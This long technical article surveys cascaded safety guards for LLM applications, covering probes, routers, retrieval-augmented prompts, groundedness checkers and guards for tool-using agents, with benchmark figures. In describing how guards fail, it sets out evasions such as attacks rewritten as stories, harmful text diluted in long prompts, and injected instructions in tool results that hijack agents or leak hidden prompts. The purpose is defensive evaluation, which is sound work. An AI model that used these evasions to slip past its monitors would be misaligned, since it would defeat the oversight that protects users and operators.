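Whether a cascade is worthwhile also depends on traffic. YuFeng-XGuard takes 51 ms per request, so a million requests would occupy a GPU for about 14 hours even without batching. If the shop gets that many in a month, a cascade that cuts the work by 90% saves it 13 hours of GPU time, which hardly justifies maintaining a second model. For a company with Anthropic's traffic, the same percentage saves a great deal of GPU time.

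The shop may also be unable to use a probe, because providers of hosted LLMs generally don't give customers access to activations. It would have to run an open model itself. Each probe works with the activations of only one model, so the shop would have to train a new probe if it replaced the LLM.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Google has also deployed probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes developed to detect prompts that ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. Such prompts are difficult for a guard to identify because security professionals ask many of the same questions as attackers.

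The cascade applies two thresholds to the probe's score. It passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, blocks those above the upper one, and sends the rest to an LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions for judging them. The next table compares the main probe alone with Flash alone.

| Type of prompt | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, short | Wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
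| Ordinary, very long | Wrongly flagged | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | Wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | Missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Publicly known jailbreaks | Missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks that an LLM rewrote as stories | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Flash and the probe have clearly different strengths, which a cascade requires. Kramár and colleagues combine the errors into one score that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Flash's error on this score is 2.04% and the probe's is 2.64%, but the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much. The cascade has a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

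The cost saving is far too large to be due to chance, but the gain in accuracy could be. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, and the researchers picked the cascade's best operating point after seeing the test results. The paper also gives two figures for the share of prompts sent to Flash, 8% in the main text and about 3% in an appendix. If every prompt cost the same, even the 3% figure would reduce the cost only 33-fold. But the test prompts range from a sentence to a million tokens, so the cascade could save more if it sent mainly short ones to Flash.

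These results also only partly support Anthropic's argument that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations, which probes read, than its final output. Google's probe caught more of the known jailbreaks than Flash but missed twice as many of the attacks rewritten as stories, so a probe may be harder to fool with some tricks and easier with others. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense.

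Long prompts caused the worst failures. A simple probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, compared with 14% in short ones, because a few harmful sentences barely affect an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. A probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily still missed 88%. In a cascade, either probe would have passed many of these attacks without sending them to Flash, much as GuardChain's first classifier passed attacks in unfamiliar words with high confidence.

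Training on long prompts could fix this but cost 22 times as much, so the researchers instead changed how the probe combines its scores. The new version averages scores over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, so a short harmful passage counts fully however long the prompt is. It missed only 3% of the long attacks, although all its training prompts were short. A team that tested its first stage only on short messages wouldn't have noticed the problem.

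### Predicting when the large guard will help

Most cascades escalate when the first stage is unsure. In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead tried to predict whether the larger guard would correct the smaller one's mistake. This is more useful than predicting uncertainty alone, and it is close to the ideal rule that Jitkrittum and colleagues derived.

A hypothetical perfect router between two versions of Llama Guard 3 scored higher than either version alone on 1,689 prompts and replies from a public benchmark. It used the 8-billion-parameter version only when that version was right and the 1-billion-parameter version was wrong, which happened in 86 cases (5.09%). The small version scored an F1 of 0.670, the large version 0.705, and the perfect router 0.810.

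That result shows the guards make different mistakes, but it overstates what a real system could achieve, because the perfect router has to know the right answer in advance. If each guard's answer were a coin flip, the router would still be right 75% of the time, because it would fail only when both guards were wrong.

The real router is a small neural network that reads the small guard's internal state after the last token. It can therefore escalate a case even when the small guard is confident, which a rule based on uncertainty can't do. Lee and colleagues measured how well the router identified cases that needed the large guard. Its F1 averaged 0.50 across six benchmarks, compared with 0.35 for the uncertainty rule. The uncertainty rule did better only on OpenAI's moderation set.

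With this router, the cascade was about as accurate as the large guard alone and added less delay than the cascades with other routing rules. It was far less accurate than a cascade with a perfect router. One reason is that the small guard's internal state contains no information about what the large guard has learned. Giving the router the large guard's internal state too improved its accuracy, but made the system slower than running the large guard on every input.

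The router also depends on its training data. Few examples show the large guard correcting the small one, so the researchers had an LLM write seven paraphrases of each example to get more. A team training a router on its own traffic would need labeled examples and both guards' verdicts on them, and would have to retrain the router whenever it changed either guard.

### Starting with the topic

OpenAI uses a first stage with an easier task than the second. Cunningham and colleagues quote its GPT-5 system card, which describes a fast classifier that determines only whether content is related to biology. If it is, a model that uses more compute decides whether the content is dangerous.

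With GPT-5.6, a predecessor of the current GPT-6 models, OpenAI added activation classifiers for sensitive subjects to two models, Sol and Terra. These can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still generating it. Other automated systems look across several conversations for unsafe patterns that a check on a single conversation could not find. The security vendor NeuralTrust says the topic filter in GPT-5.6 covers cybersecurity as well as biology, and that the second stage is a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. It also says that when an activation classifier fires, the system pauses the reply, then blocks or resumes it based on a separate check.

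A topic filter can have high recall on plainly worded requests, because recognizing biology is much easier than recognizing dangerous intent. It is more likely to miss a disguised request that doesn't look like biology. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of an attack instead, which may help it catch disguised requests but is harder to learn.

The escalation rate of a topic filter depends on who uses the product. A filter for biology would escalate few conversations in a general chatbot, but nearly all of them in an app for biology students, where it would save almost no compute. The second stage would also have to separate the rare dangerous request from ordinary coursework by itself.

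The online shop could use the same approach to catch false refund promises. A small classifier could pick out the replies that mention refunds, perhaps 15% of all replies, and an LLM could check only those against the refund policy. If the classifier cost 2% as much as the LLM check, the total would be 17% of the cost of checking every reply with the LLM (0.02 + 0.15). The shop would need to test the classifier on indirect promises that never mention refunds, such as "you won't be out of pocket".

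## What changes when the application retrieves documents?

A customer who asks the online shop's assistant about a lost parcel might type 20 words. If the software then fetches five help pages of about 1,200 words each, the LLM's prompt is about 6,000 words, and the customer wrote only 0.3% of it. The rest comes from the shop's staff, manufacturers, the courier, or other customers who reviewed a product.

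Some retrieved text is alarming but harmless, such as a warning about the gases formed by mixing bleach with other cleaners. Much of it is instructions for human readers, such as a manual's direction to hold a button for ten seconds, and an injection detector has to distinguish these from text meant to instruct the LLM. Few guards have been trained on prompts that contain retrieved documents. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) note in *LongGuard* that developers train and test guards almost exclusively on short text.

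### Harmless documents change verdicts

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a guard changes its verdict when harmless documents accompany a question. It tested Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and two general-purpose OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which were given Llama Guard's instructions so they would act as guards.

The team collected 6,795 harmful queries from seven benchmarks and used a keyword search to fetch five English Wikipedia passages for each. Each guard classified the query alone, then the query with its passages. To test output checks, the team had eight LLMs answer the combined prompts, which produced 54,179 responses. Each guard classified every response twice, once given the query alone and once given the query with its passages.

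The flip rate is the share of cases in which the two verdicts differ. It should be zero, since a harmless passage doesn't make a harmful request any safer.

| | Input checks | Output checks |
|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five guards | 3–24% | 5–15% |
| Guard with the most flips | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-20b |
| Flips from right to wrong | 72% | 64% of a sample of 150 |

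In input checks, the guards missed an average of 7.3 percentage points more of the harmful queries when the retrieved passages were included. Llama Guard 4 did much worse. Its verdict flipped on 24% of the queries, and in nine in ten of those flips it caught the query alone but missed it among the passages. The net effect was that it missed about 19 more of every 100 harmful queries.

The responses had no reference labels, so the researchers judged 30 flips per guard by hand. The share that went from right to wrong ranged from 33% for Llama Guard 3 to 80% for Llama Guard 4, though 30 cases per guard are too few for a precise figure. Stability also depended on whether a guard was checking inputs or outputs. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable of the Llama Guards on inputs but the most stable on outputs, while gpt-oss-20b fell from second most stable of the five guards on inputs to least stable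 on outputs.

She and her colleagues then repeated the test with 1,569 harmless queries that resemble harmful ones. Input verdicts flipped in about 14% of cases. A third of these flips were from right to wrong, and the rest removed false alarms. The passages therefore pushed verdicts toward "safe" for both kinds of query. The researchers suggest that guards may associate encyclopedic text with safe content, or may default to "safe" when the input is complicated. A shop's pages could have a different effect, especially if they include warnings about bleach.

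The team also varied the conditions to see what caused the flips:

- Number of passages: one passage caused nearly as many flips as ten. As an output check, gpt-oss-20b flipped on 12.4% of cases with one passage and 15.5% with eight. But the flips became more harmful. For Llama Guard 4 as an input check, the share from right to wrong rose from 55% with one passage to 95% with ten.
- Relevance: replacing the passages with random ones reduced output flips by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points for four of the five guards. On inputs the effect was mixed, and Llama Guard 4 flipped more often.
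- Search method: a tool that matches meaning instead of keywords lowered most flip rates, but many flips remained.
- The LLM that wrote the response: Gemma 7B's responses gave Llama Guard 2 and 4 their lowest flip rates and gpt-oss-20b its highest.

The study didn't vary the safety of the documents, which all came from Wikipedia.

She et al. tried two remedies. Letting gpt-oss-120b reason for longer cut its flip rate by only about 0.5 percentage points on inputs and 1.5 on outputs. The smaller gpt-oss model used up its tokens before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases. Telling the guards to ignore the retrieved passages reduced output flips for all five guards and input flips for three. On inputs, however, a larger share of the remaining flips changed a correct verdict to an incorrect one for four of the five guards.

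A simpler option is to run the harm check on the customer's question without the documents, as in the study's baseline. Bedrock Guardrails supports this, but the documents then need a separate check.

### Splitting long prompts

Many guards can't process a 6,000-word prompt at once. If a guard was trained on texts of up to about 300 words, as GLiNER Guard was, the application has to truncate the prompt or split it.

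If the guard reads only the first 300 words, it covers 5% of the prompt. It may miss the customer's question, because RAG prompts often put the documents first and the question last, as the template in She and colleagues' study did. If it read the last 300 words instead, it would cover the question but miss nearly all the documents.

Splitting the prompt gives 20 pieces. If the software blocks the prompt when any piece is flagged, the pieces act like a blocking chain of 20 checks. With a false positive rate of 0.5% per piece and independent errors, the rate for the whole prompt is

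1 − 0.995²⁰ = 9.5%.

To keep the false positive rate for the whole prompt at 1%, the guard would need a rate of about 0.05% per piece. Splitting can also cut a harmful sentence in half. Overlapping the pieces by 50 words prevents most such cuts, but it raises the number of pieces to 24 and the prompt's false positive rate to 11.3%.

A guard with a longer input window avoids splitting the input but can still miss harmful text. Chen and colleagues placed short labeled texts inside harmless Wikipedia articles and varied the total length from about 250 to 32,000 words. Across 15 guard configurations, average recall fell from 73% to 23%. The table shows six of these configurations.

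| Guard | Recall at 250 words | At 4,000 words | At 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 83.0% | 70.1% | 32.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55.5% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% |

To test whether length itself was the problem, the researchers filled the space with copies of the harmful text instead of harmless articles. Recall then fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the loss comes from dilution. The guards caught 74% of cases when harmful text made up at least half of the prompt, but only 32% when it made up less than 0.5%. The shop customer's 20 words would be in the under-0.5% group.

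She et al. found little difference in the flip rate between one passage and ten, but their prompts were much shorter than 32,000 words. The flip rate also counts both corrections and new mistakes, so it can stay the same while misses increase.

Splitting a text counteracts dilution because the harmful part makes up more of the piece that contains it. In Chen and colleagues' version, the guard first checks the whole text. If it finds nothing, the software may split the text into pieces of 64 to 512 words, depending on the length, and flag the text if the guard flags any piece. This raised the average F1 of six guards on the longest texts from 40 to 79. PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, which already handled long text fairly well, gained less than two points on average across five tests.

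The F1 scores probably overstate how well splitting would work for the shop, because more than half of the benchmark's texts are harmful. Splitting also takes more computation, because the guard processes most harmless prompts twice and its own instructions again with every piece. The researchers also tested a method that adds little computation. It strengthens the parts of the model that pick out harmful text, but it needs access to the model's internals, and its average gain was 13 points, compared with 22 for splitting.

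### When to check a document

The shop can check a help page when the software adds it to the search index, retrieves it, or joins it to the customer's question. Suppose the shop has 2,000 pages of 1,200 words each and uses five pages for each of its million requests.

| Time of check | Words the guard reads | Can the verdict be out of date? | Does the guard see the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indexing | 2.4 million, plus edited pages | Yes | No |
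| Retrieval | 6 billion | No | No |
| Together with the question | 6 billion, plus the questions | No | Yes |

Checking pages at indexing takes a tiny fraction of the work, and no customer is waiting, so the shop can use a slow, accurate guard and have an employee review the flags. If the guard wrongly flags 0.5% of pages, the employee could clear those ten pages in an hour.

The same ten mistakes could do far more damage at retrieval, because a guard usually classifies the same text the same way. If one of the ten wrongly flagged pages is the refund policy, the shop would block every question that retrieves it. The earlier figure of 9.5% assumes independent errors, but when the documents are fixed, the share of customers affected depends on which pages the guard gets wrong.

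A verdict made during indexing goes out of date when someone edits the page or the team updates the guard. The shop could recheck its 2,000 pages in minutes. The Wikipedia collection in She et al. has 27.9 million passages, and at 20 ms each, rechecking them one by one would take a GPU more than six days. The software can store each verdict with a fingerprint of the text and the guard's version, then repeat the check only if either has changed. Pages fetched live from the web and emails that customers paste in still need a check at the time of use.

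The larger weakness of checking a document alone is that harm can depend on the question. For *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) wrote harmful questions whose answers appear in ordinary Wikipedia articles, then asked five LLMs 346 of them under four conditions. The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly, so lower is safer.

| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | Related articles only | Random articles |
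|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Every model gave far more harmful answers when the right article was in the prompt. A check at indexing would have to either let these articles through or remove much of an encyclopedia. How often a model refused without documents was also a poor guide to how it behaved with them. Qwen answered fewer of the questions than Gemma without documents, but more with the right article.

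An output check can catch some, but not all, such answers if it also sees the question. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard judge the answers, and counted an answer as unsafe if at least two of the three flagged it. The rates of unsafe answers were lower than the rates of correct answers, although some correct answers may not have been harmful enough to flag.

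The best time for a check therefore depends on what it looks for. Hidden instructions are suspicious whatever the customer asks, and in an agent they might trigger a tool call, so the shop can check for them when it indexes documents. It can check for personal data then too. To judge harm, the guard needs the question and preferably the answer.

### Does the answer match the documents?

Groundedness means that the documents support the answer. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) defines it by the retrieved text alone. If the shop's refund page is out of date, an answer that repeats it is grounded but wrong.

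An ungrounded answer can consist entirely of details from the documents. In an example from IBM, a document gives July 16, 1964 as the first showing of an Andy Warhol film and December 24, 1922 as the birth date of Jonas Mekas, who showed it. The answer states that Mekas first showed the film on December 24, 1922. A keyword search would find every part of that statement in the document, so the checker has to work out which date belongs to which event.

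Some checkers give one verdict for the whole answer, while others mark the unsupported words. Marking them is more useful to the shop, which could remove a false refund promise and keep the rest of the reply.

*Deepchecks* (2026) describes a multi-step checker. A small language model picks out the factual statements in the answer. For each statement, the checker finds the most relevant document passages and scores how well they support it, then combines the scores. If the first step misses a statement, such as a refund promise, the later steps never check it. A true statement can also look unsupported if the search finds the wrong passage.

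When an application retrieves and reasons in several steps, an early step can misread a document and later steps can follow logically from the mistake. A check that compares each step only with the one before it will pass all of those later steps. *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (Mishra, 2026) instead compares every step with the documents retrieved at the start, and also tracks changes in meaning and confidence. In the paper's tests, this method detected 89.4% of such errors with a false positive rate of 5.3%, and cut the spread of errors by 82.1%, compared with 18.5% for checks on the final output alone. It added an average of 215 ms per stage, or just over a second for a five-stage application.

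### One model or a separate checker?

IBM's Granite Guardian covers both harm and the typical faults of RAG. The latest version, Granite Guardian 4.1, is an 8-billion-parameter decoder from April 2026. It directly replaces version 3.3, according to IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models*. It has three criteria for RAG:

| Criterion | Example of a failure at the shop |
|---|---|
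| Context relevance | A customer asks about a lost parcel, and the software fetches the page on damaged goods |
| Groundedness | The policy requires the courier to confirm the loss, but the reply promises an immediate refund |
| Answer relevance | The customer asks for a refund, and the reply explains how to change a password |

Granite Guardian judges one criterion per call, with written reasoning if the developer wants it. Checking a reply for harm and all three RAG faults therefore takes four calls, even with a single model. According to IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*, the criterion goes in the last message, after the conversation. If the documents and conversation are the same in each call, serving software that stores its earlier computation could process them once and reuse the result in the other calls.

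The usual test for groundedness is LLM-AggreFact, which *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* describes as testing whether evidence documents support a statement. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported statements that a checker passes and the share of unsupported ones that it catches. Guessing would score 50%. One part of the test, RAGTruth, uses answers from RAG systems.

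The table compares Granite Guardian with two models built only to check groundedness. The scores for those two models come from *HalluGuard* (2025), which introduced the smaller one. The paper's scores for Granite Guardian 3.3 are almost identical to IBM's, so the two sets of results are probably comparable.

| Model | Parameters | Harm, F1 | Groundedness, all datasets | Groundedness, RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
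| Granite Guardian 4.1 | 8 billion | 79 | 76.0% | 83.4% |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 with reasoning | 8 billion | 78 | 76.4% | 84.1% |
| MiniCheck | 7 billion | – | 77.4% | 84.0% |
| HalluGuard | 4 billion | – | 75.7% | 84.0% |

The specialists have almost no advantage in accuracy. The first version of IBM's model already came second on average when *Granite Guardian* (2024) compared it with three dedicated checkers. HalluGuard matches the larger models on RAGTruth with about half the parameters, so a separate checker may need less compute. Other specialists are harder to compare. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) does not rank its own method against MiniCheck and another detector because they differ in training data, test settings and metrics.

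None of these models is accurate enough to block replies by itself. Suppose a checker with a balanced accuracy of 84% makes both kinds of error at the same rate, so it wrongly flags 16% of supported statements. If a reply contains five supported statements and the errors are independent, the checker would flag at least one of them 58% of the time. The shop could check only statements about refunds. When one is flagged, it could show the customer the policy itself or have the LLM rewrite the reply.

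Scores also vary widely between kinds of text, which an average doesn't show. Without reasoning, Granite Guardian 4.1 scores 88.9% on one of the 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact but only about 60% on two others, one of which consists of expert questions. So the shop would need to test any checker on its own policies and replies. IBM trained and tested Granite Guardian only in English, so a shop with customers who use other languages would have to test it separately in those languages.

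When one model handles every check, a team that upgrades to improve one check may get worse results on others. IBM Research made version 4.1 much better than version 3.3 at applying criteria that developers write themselves. On a test of whether replies follow several instructions at once, balanced accuracy without reasoning rose from 45.8% to 84.4%. But F1 for harm fell from 81 to 79, and groundedness on a set of news summaries fell from 66.9% to 59.8%.

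IBM's *Granite Guardian Library* is a compromise between using one model and using several. It contains adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how a shared base model behaves. One adapter checks for both harm and RAG faults, and others have narrower tasks in safety, factuality or policy compliance. A team can update one adapter without affecting the outputs of the others, and needs to keep only one copy of the base model in memory.

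## What changes when the application is an agent?

An agent may call tools dozens of times to finish one task, so a classifier that checks every call has dozens of chances to make a mistake. Suppose a complicated return takes the online shop's agent 50 tool calls, and a classifier with a 1% false positive rate checks each one. If the errors are independent, the classifier wrongly stops at least one call in 39% of harmless tasks (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). This is the formula for a blocking chain, with calls in place of checks. The delays also add up, because the agent usually needs the result of one call before it can choose the next. The table assumes 150 ms per check.

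| Calls checked per task | Harmless tasks interrupted | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.75 s |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.5 s |
| 50 | 39% | 7.5 s |
| 200 | 87% | 30 s |

If errors were independent, the classifier would need a false positive rate of about 0.02% per call to interrupt only 1% of 50-call tasks. In practice, errors within a task are related, since a classifier that wrongly flags one lookup will probably flag similar ones. Fewer tasks are then interrupted, but those that are may be interrupted repeatedly.

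A false positive rate for an agent's guard means little unless you know whether it is per call or per run. *DreamGuard* (2026) uses the share of safe runs in which the guard intervenes at least once. By that measure, a guard that wrongly flags 0.4% of calls would have a false positive rate of about 18% if every run had 50 calls.

The delay a guard adds may matter less than its errors, because agents are slow themselves. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) timed 277 steps and found that the agent took 3.75 seconds per step, Llama Guard 3 took 0.15 seconds, and a guard that writes out its reasons took 1.57 seconds. Over a 50-step task, which would take the agent about three minutes, Llama Guard 3 would add 7.5 seconds and the slower guard would add 79 seconds.

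Classifiers may also make more mistakes on actions than on messages. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guards for agents that act in a physical environment. On safe tasks, Llama Guard raised false alarms 2.68% of the time when it checked the agent's inputs and 18.39% when it checked the agent's plans. This is probably because detailed plans contain verbs that sound dangerous out of context. A kitchen robot's plan might include "pick up the knife".

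### Harmless steps that add up to harm

Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent to find a missing parcel. The agent looks up a neighbor's order, in case the courier mixed up two deliveries, and then emails the customer. Both actions are routine, but if the email contains the neighbor's address, the shop has leaked personal data. A classifier given only the email can't determine whose address it contains. It also needs the earlier steps, which show where the address came from, and the customer's request, which helps establish whether there was a good reason to send it.

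*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives its classifier the user's request, the descriptions of the available tools, all earlier calls with their results, and the call that the agent wants to make next. To create training data, it simulates a run up to a risky moment and then continues it in three ways: the agent takes the unsafe action, declines it, or notices the risk and finishes the task safely. Because the three versions share the same history, the classifier has to learn which action makes a run unsafe. The training data also includes harmless runs that use the same tools, so that the classifier doesn't learn to flag calls just because of the tool's name. Adding these runs raised F1 on one test from 69.2 to 75.2.

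Guards trained on chat messages do badly at detecting unsafe agent runs. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, compares guards on ATBench, a set of 1,000 complete agent runs, about half of them unsafe. Llama Guard 3 catches 3.8% of the unsafe runs, Llama Guard 4 catches 30.9% and Qwen3Guard catches 0.4%. The laboratory's own 4-billion-parameter guard catches 80.3%. That guard has an advantage because the laboratory also built ATBench and used similar methods to generate the guard's training data, but the gap is too large for this to explain it fully.

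The high recall comes with many false alarms. AgentDoG 1.5's precision and recall imply that it wrongly flags about 35% of ATBench's safe runs. Another version, also trained to identify each risk's source and type, catches 75.7% of unsafe runs and flags about 19% of safe ones. Some of the safe runs are hard to classify because they include malicious instructions that the agent handled properly. A shop's ordinary runs should cause fewer false alarms.

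### One verdict before the reply

AgentDoG 1.5 avoids repeated checks by judging the whole run once. While the agent works, software records the user's messages, the tool calls, their results, and the agent's reasoning if it is available. The software holds back the final reply until the guard has checked this record, then delivers or blocks the reply.

*AgentDoG 1.5* gives two practical reasons for checking just before the agent replies instead of at each tool call. Long tasks can involve hundreds of tool calls, so checking each one would make the agent noticeably slower. Agent frameworks also differ in where they let developers insert a check, but the common ones all allow one just before the reply.

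By the time the guard blocks a reply, tool calls such as a refund have already taken effect. Blocking the reply could make things worse, because an honest customer who sees no confirmation may ask for the refund again. The laboratory accepts that its guard can't prevent harm from earlier actions and recommends combining it with permission limits and checks on selected tool calls.

Its tests don't measure how much this matters, because they include only cases in which blocking the reply could supposedly still prevent the harm. They exclude many of the original attacks in one benchmark, CIK-Bench, because those attacks do their damage before the reply, which leaves 35 cases. The table shows how many unsafe replies reached the user.

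| Test | Cases | No guard | Qwen3Guard, 4B | Llama Guard 3, 8B | AgentDoG 1.5, 0.8B | AgentDoG 1.5, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawSafety | 16 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| AgentHazard | 260 | 109 | 109 | 109 | 76 | 70 |
| CIK-Bench | 35 | 33 | 32 | 14 | 30 | 15 |

AgentDoG 1.5 has a clear advantage over Llama Guard 3 only on AgentHazard, where an unsafe reply reveals hidden prompts or other internal information. Even there, its larger version misses 64% of the leaks. The other two tests are too small to show which is better.

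The objection also applies to ClawSafety, which counts a reply as unsafe if it indicates that the agent has completed a harmful financial action. Blocking the reply removes that indication, so the guard would get credit even if the payment had already gone through.

A single check by the larger version saves time only compared with running the same slow guard on every call, which would take about seven to nine minutes for 50 calls. The larger version produces its first token within about 0.3 seconds, but it writes an analysis before its verdict, for an average of 377 to 493 tokens in all. At the measured speeds, a verdict takes about 8 to 10.5 seconds. Fifty checks by a guard that takes 150 ms each would take 7.5 seconds.

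### Checking each call before it runs

Three months after AgentDoG 1.5, researchers at the same laboratory released StepGuard, which can judge each call before it runs. It takes about 600 ms per call. Tasks in their test averaged 4.2 calls, so StepGuard added 2.5 seconds per task, or about 7% of the total time.

Zheng and colleagues tested StepGuard on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two benchmarks in which text returned by tools contains instructions meant to hijack the agent. Compared with no guard, StepGuard reduced the average rate of successful attacks by 77%, while the agent's completion rate on harmless tasks fell by 2.8 percentage points. On AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, StepGuard lowered the score for harmful behavior from 22.8 to 3.4, but it also reduced completion of harmless tasks from 70.9% to 52.8%.

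A guard that works on complete runs may not work on single calls. When Zheng and colleagues gave the original AgentDoG individual steps, it correctly classified 98.8% of the unsafe ones but only 26.5% of the safe ones. If it were placed in front of the shop's tools, it would block nearly three in four harmless calls like those tested.

A guard can also do more than allow or block. Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian Agent Bench*, describe a benchmark of 580 tasks in areas such as email and customer service, and a guardrail that sends each proposed call to three checks at once:

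- Are the arguments complete and valid?
- Has the agent skipped a tool it should have used?
- Is the call redundant or irrelevant?

If all three checks pass, the call runs. If any fails, the agent receives an explanation, such as "Missing required parameter user_id", and can revise its plan up to twice. If the problem remains, the software blocks the call and alerts a person, who gets the full history.

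The check for skipped tools covers mistakes that a harm classifier could easily miss. If the shop's agent cancels an order without first checking whether the order is eligible, the cancellation itself looks ordinary.

With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, 429 of the 580 tasks succeeded without the guardrail. Adding the guardrail turned 30 of the 151 failures into successes and 2 of the successes into failures, which raised the success rate from 74.0% to 78.8%. The guardrail improved results for all six models tested, by 2.8 to 7.7 percentage points. Using safety instructions in the agent's prompt instead of the guardrail changed Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points and slightly lowered GPT-5.2 Pro's.

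These results measure reliability more than safety. Most of the failures are task errors, such as leaving out a required call, and only 182 of the tasks include a complication such as an error message, missing data or a prompt injection. Naik and colleagues also used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to write the tasks, grade the agents and run all three checks. People reviewed the tasks, but the guardrail's standard for a correct call may still be closer to the benchmark's than to a shop's. Each check is an LLM call, so the agent waits for an LLM before every tool it uses, although the team calls the checks lightweight and rule-based.

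The false positive rate of 0.5% (2 of 429) is per task, so a task still counts as a success if the guardrail wrongly rejects a call but the agent gets it through on the next attempt. The tasks are short, averaging about two sequential steps. At the per-step rate this implies, the guardrail would cause about 11% of 50-step tasks to fail.

### Telling the guard what the agent is for

Uber's guardrail uses one LLM and a written list of what each agent may do. For a shop's agent, the list might include tracking parcels, arranging returns and answering questions about refunds. The guardrail checks the user's message and the agent's final reply but not the tool calls in between, so the number of checks doesn't grow with the length of the task.

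An LLM drafts the list of permitted functions by reading the agent's code, tools and prompts, and the team then extends it using real traffic. The list mainly helps the classifier catch requests that are harmless but outside the agent's job. In tests by Pal and colleagues, a classifier caught 57.3% of these requests with only a general description of the agent, and 93.5% with a refined list of permitted functions. With a list of forbidden behavior, it caught only 14.5%, because no such list can cover everything outside the agent's job.

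Uber's target was for 90% of guardrail calls to finish within 100 ms. Models hosted by outside companies couldn't meet it consistently because of network and serving delays, so Uber compared five models it could run itself.

| Model | Median delay | Harmless requests approved | Out-of-scope requests approved | Attacks approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81 ms | 49–67% | 5% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 168 ms | 77–84% | 0.5% | 12% |
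| Qwen3-8B | 170 ms | 85–93% | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 150 ms | 96–99% | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 95 ms | 99–100% | 5% | 15% |

Uber chose Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Qwen3-VL-30B let through half as many attacks, but Uber rejected it because its median latency was 150 ms. The smallest model was faster than both but blocked a third to a half of harmless requests.

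A median of 95 ms leaves little room if 90% of calls must finish within 100 ms. Three features of the task helped Uber's engineers make the calls faster:

- The classifier answers with a single token, so almost all of its time goes into reading the prompt.
- About 93% of the input tokens are shared instructions and policy text, so the server can process them once and reuse the result.
- A length limit keeps the slowest requests from holding up the others.

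In later tests on one accelerator, at 5 to 50 requests a second, median latency was 19 to 25 ms and 90th-percentile latency was 57 to 61 ms, excluding network and application delays. Uber attributes only about a 30% reduction to its new serving design, so much of the drop from 95 ms probably comes from different test conditions.

The system gains this speed by not checking what the agent does between the two messages. Pal and colleagues assume that an attacker can only talk to the agent, so they exclude tampered tools and instructions hidden in documents. The output check might block a reply produced by such an attack, but it couldn't undo something the agent had already done, such as issuing a refund. The team plans to add checks on tool calls.

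### Separate scanners for text, reasoning and code

Meta's LlamaFirewall instead divides the work by the kind of material. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) presents it as an open-source last layer of defense for agents, which Meta uses in production. Meta's *LlamaFirewall Architecture* describes a policy engine that runs different scanners at different stages of the agent's work.

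| Scanner | What it reads | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | User messages and outside text, such as web pages | A small encoder looks for jailbreaks and prompt injection |
| AlignmentCheck | The agent's reasoning and actions | An LLM compares them with the user's goal |
| CodeShield | Code that the agent writes | Fixed rules look for insecure patterns |
| Custom scanners | Inputs, plans or outputs | Regular expressions or short LLM prompts |

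An injection that gets past PromptGuard 2 still has to get past AlignmentCheck, which looks for the effect of the attack instead of its wording. CodeShield checks for insecure code, which an agent can write even without an attacker.

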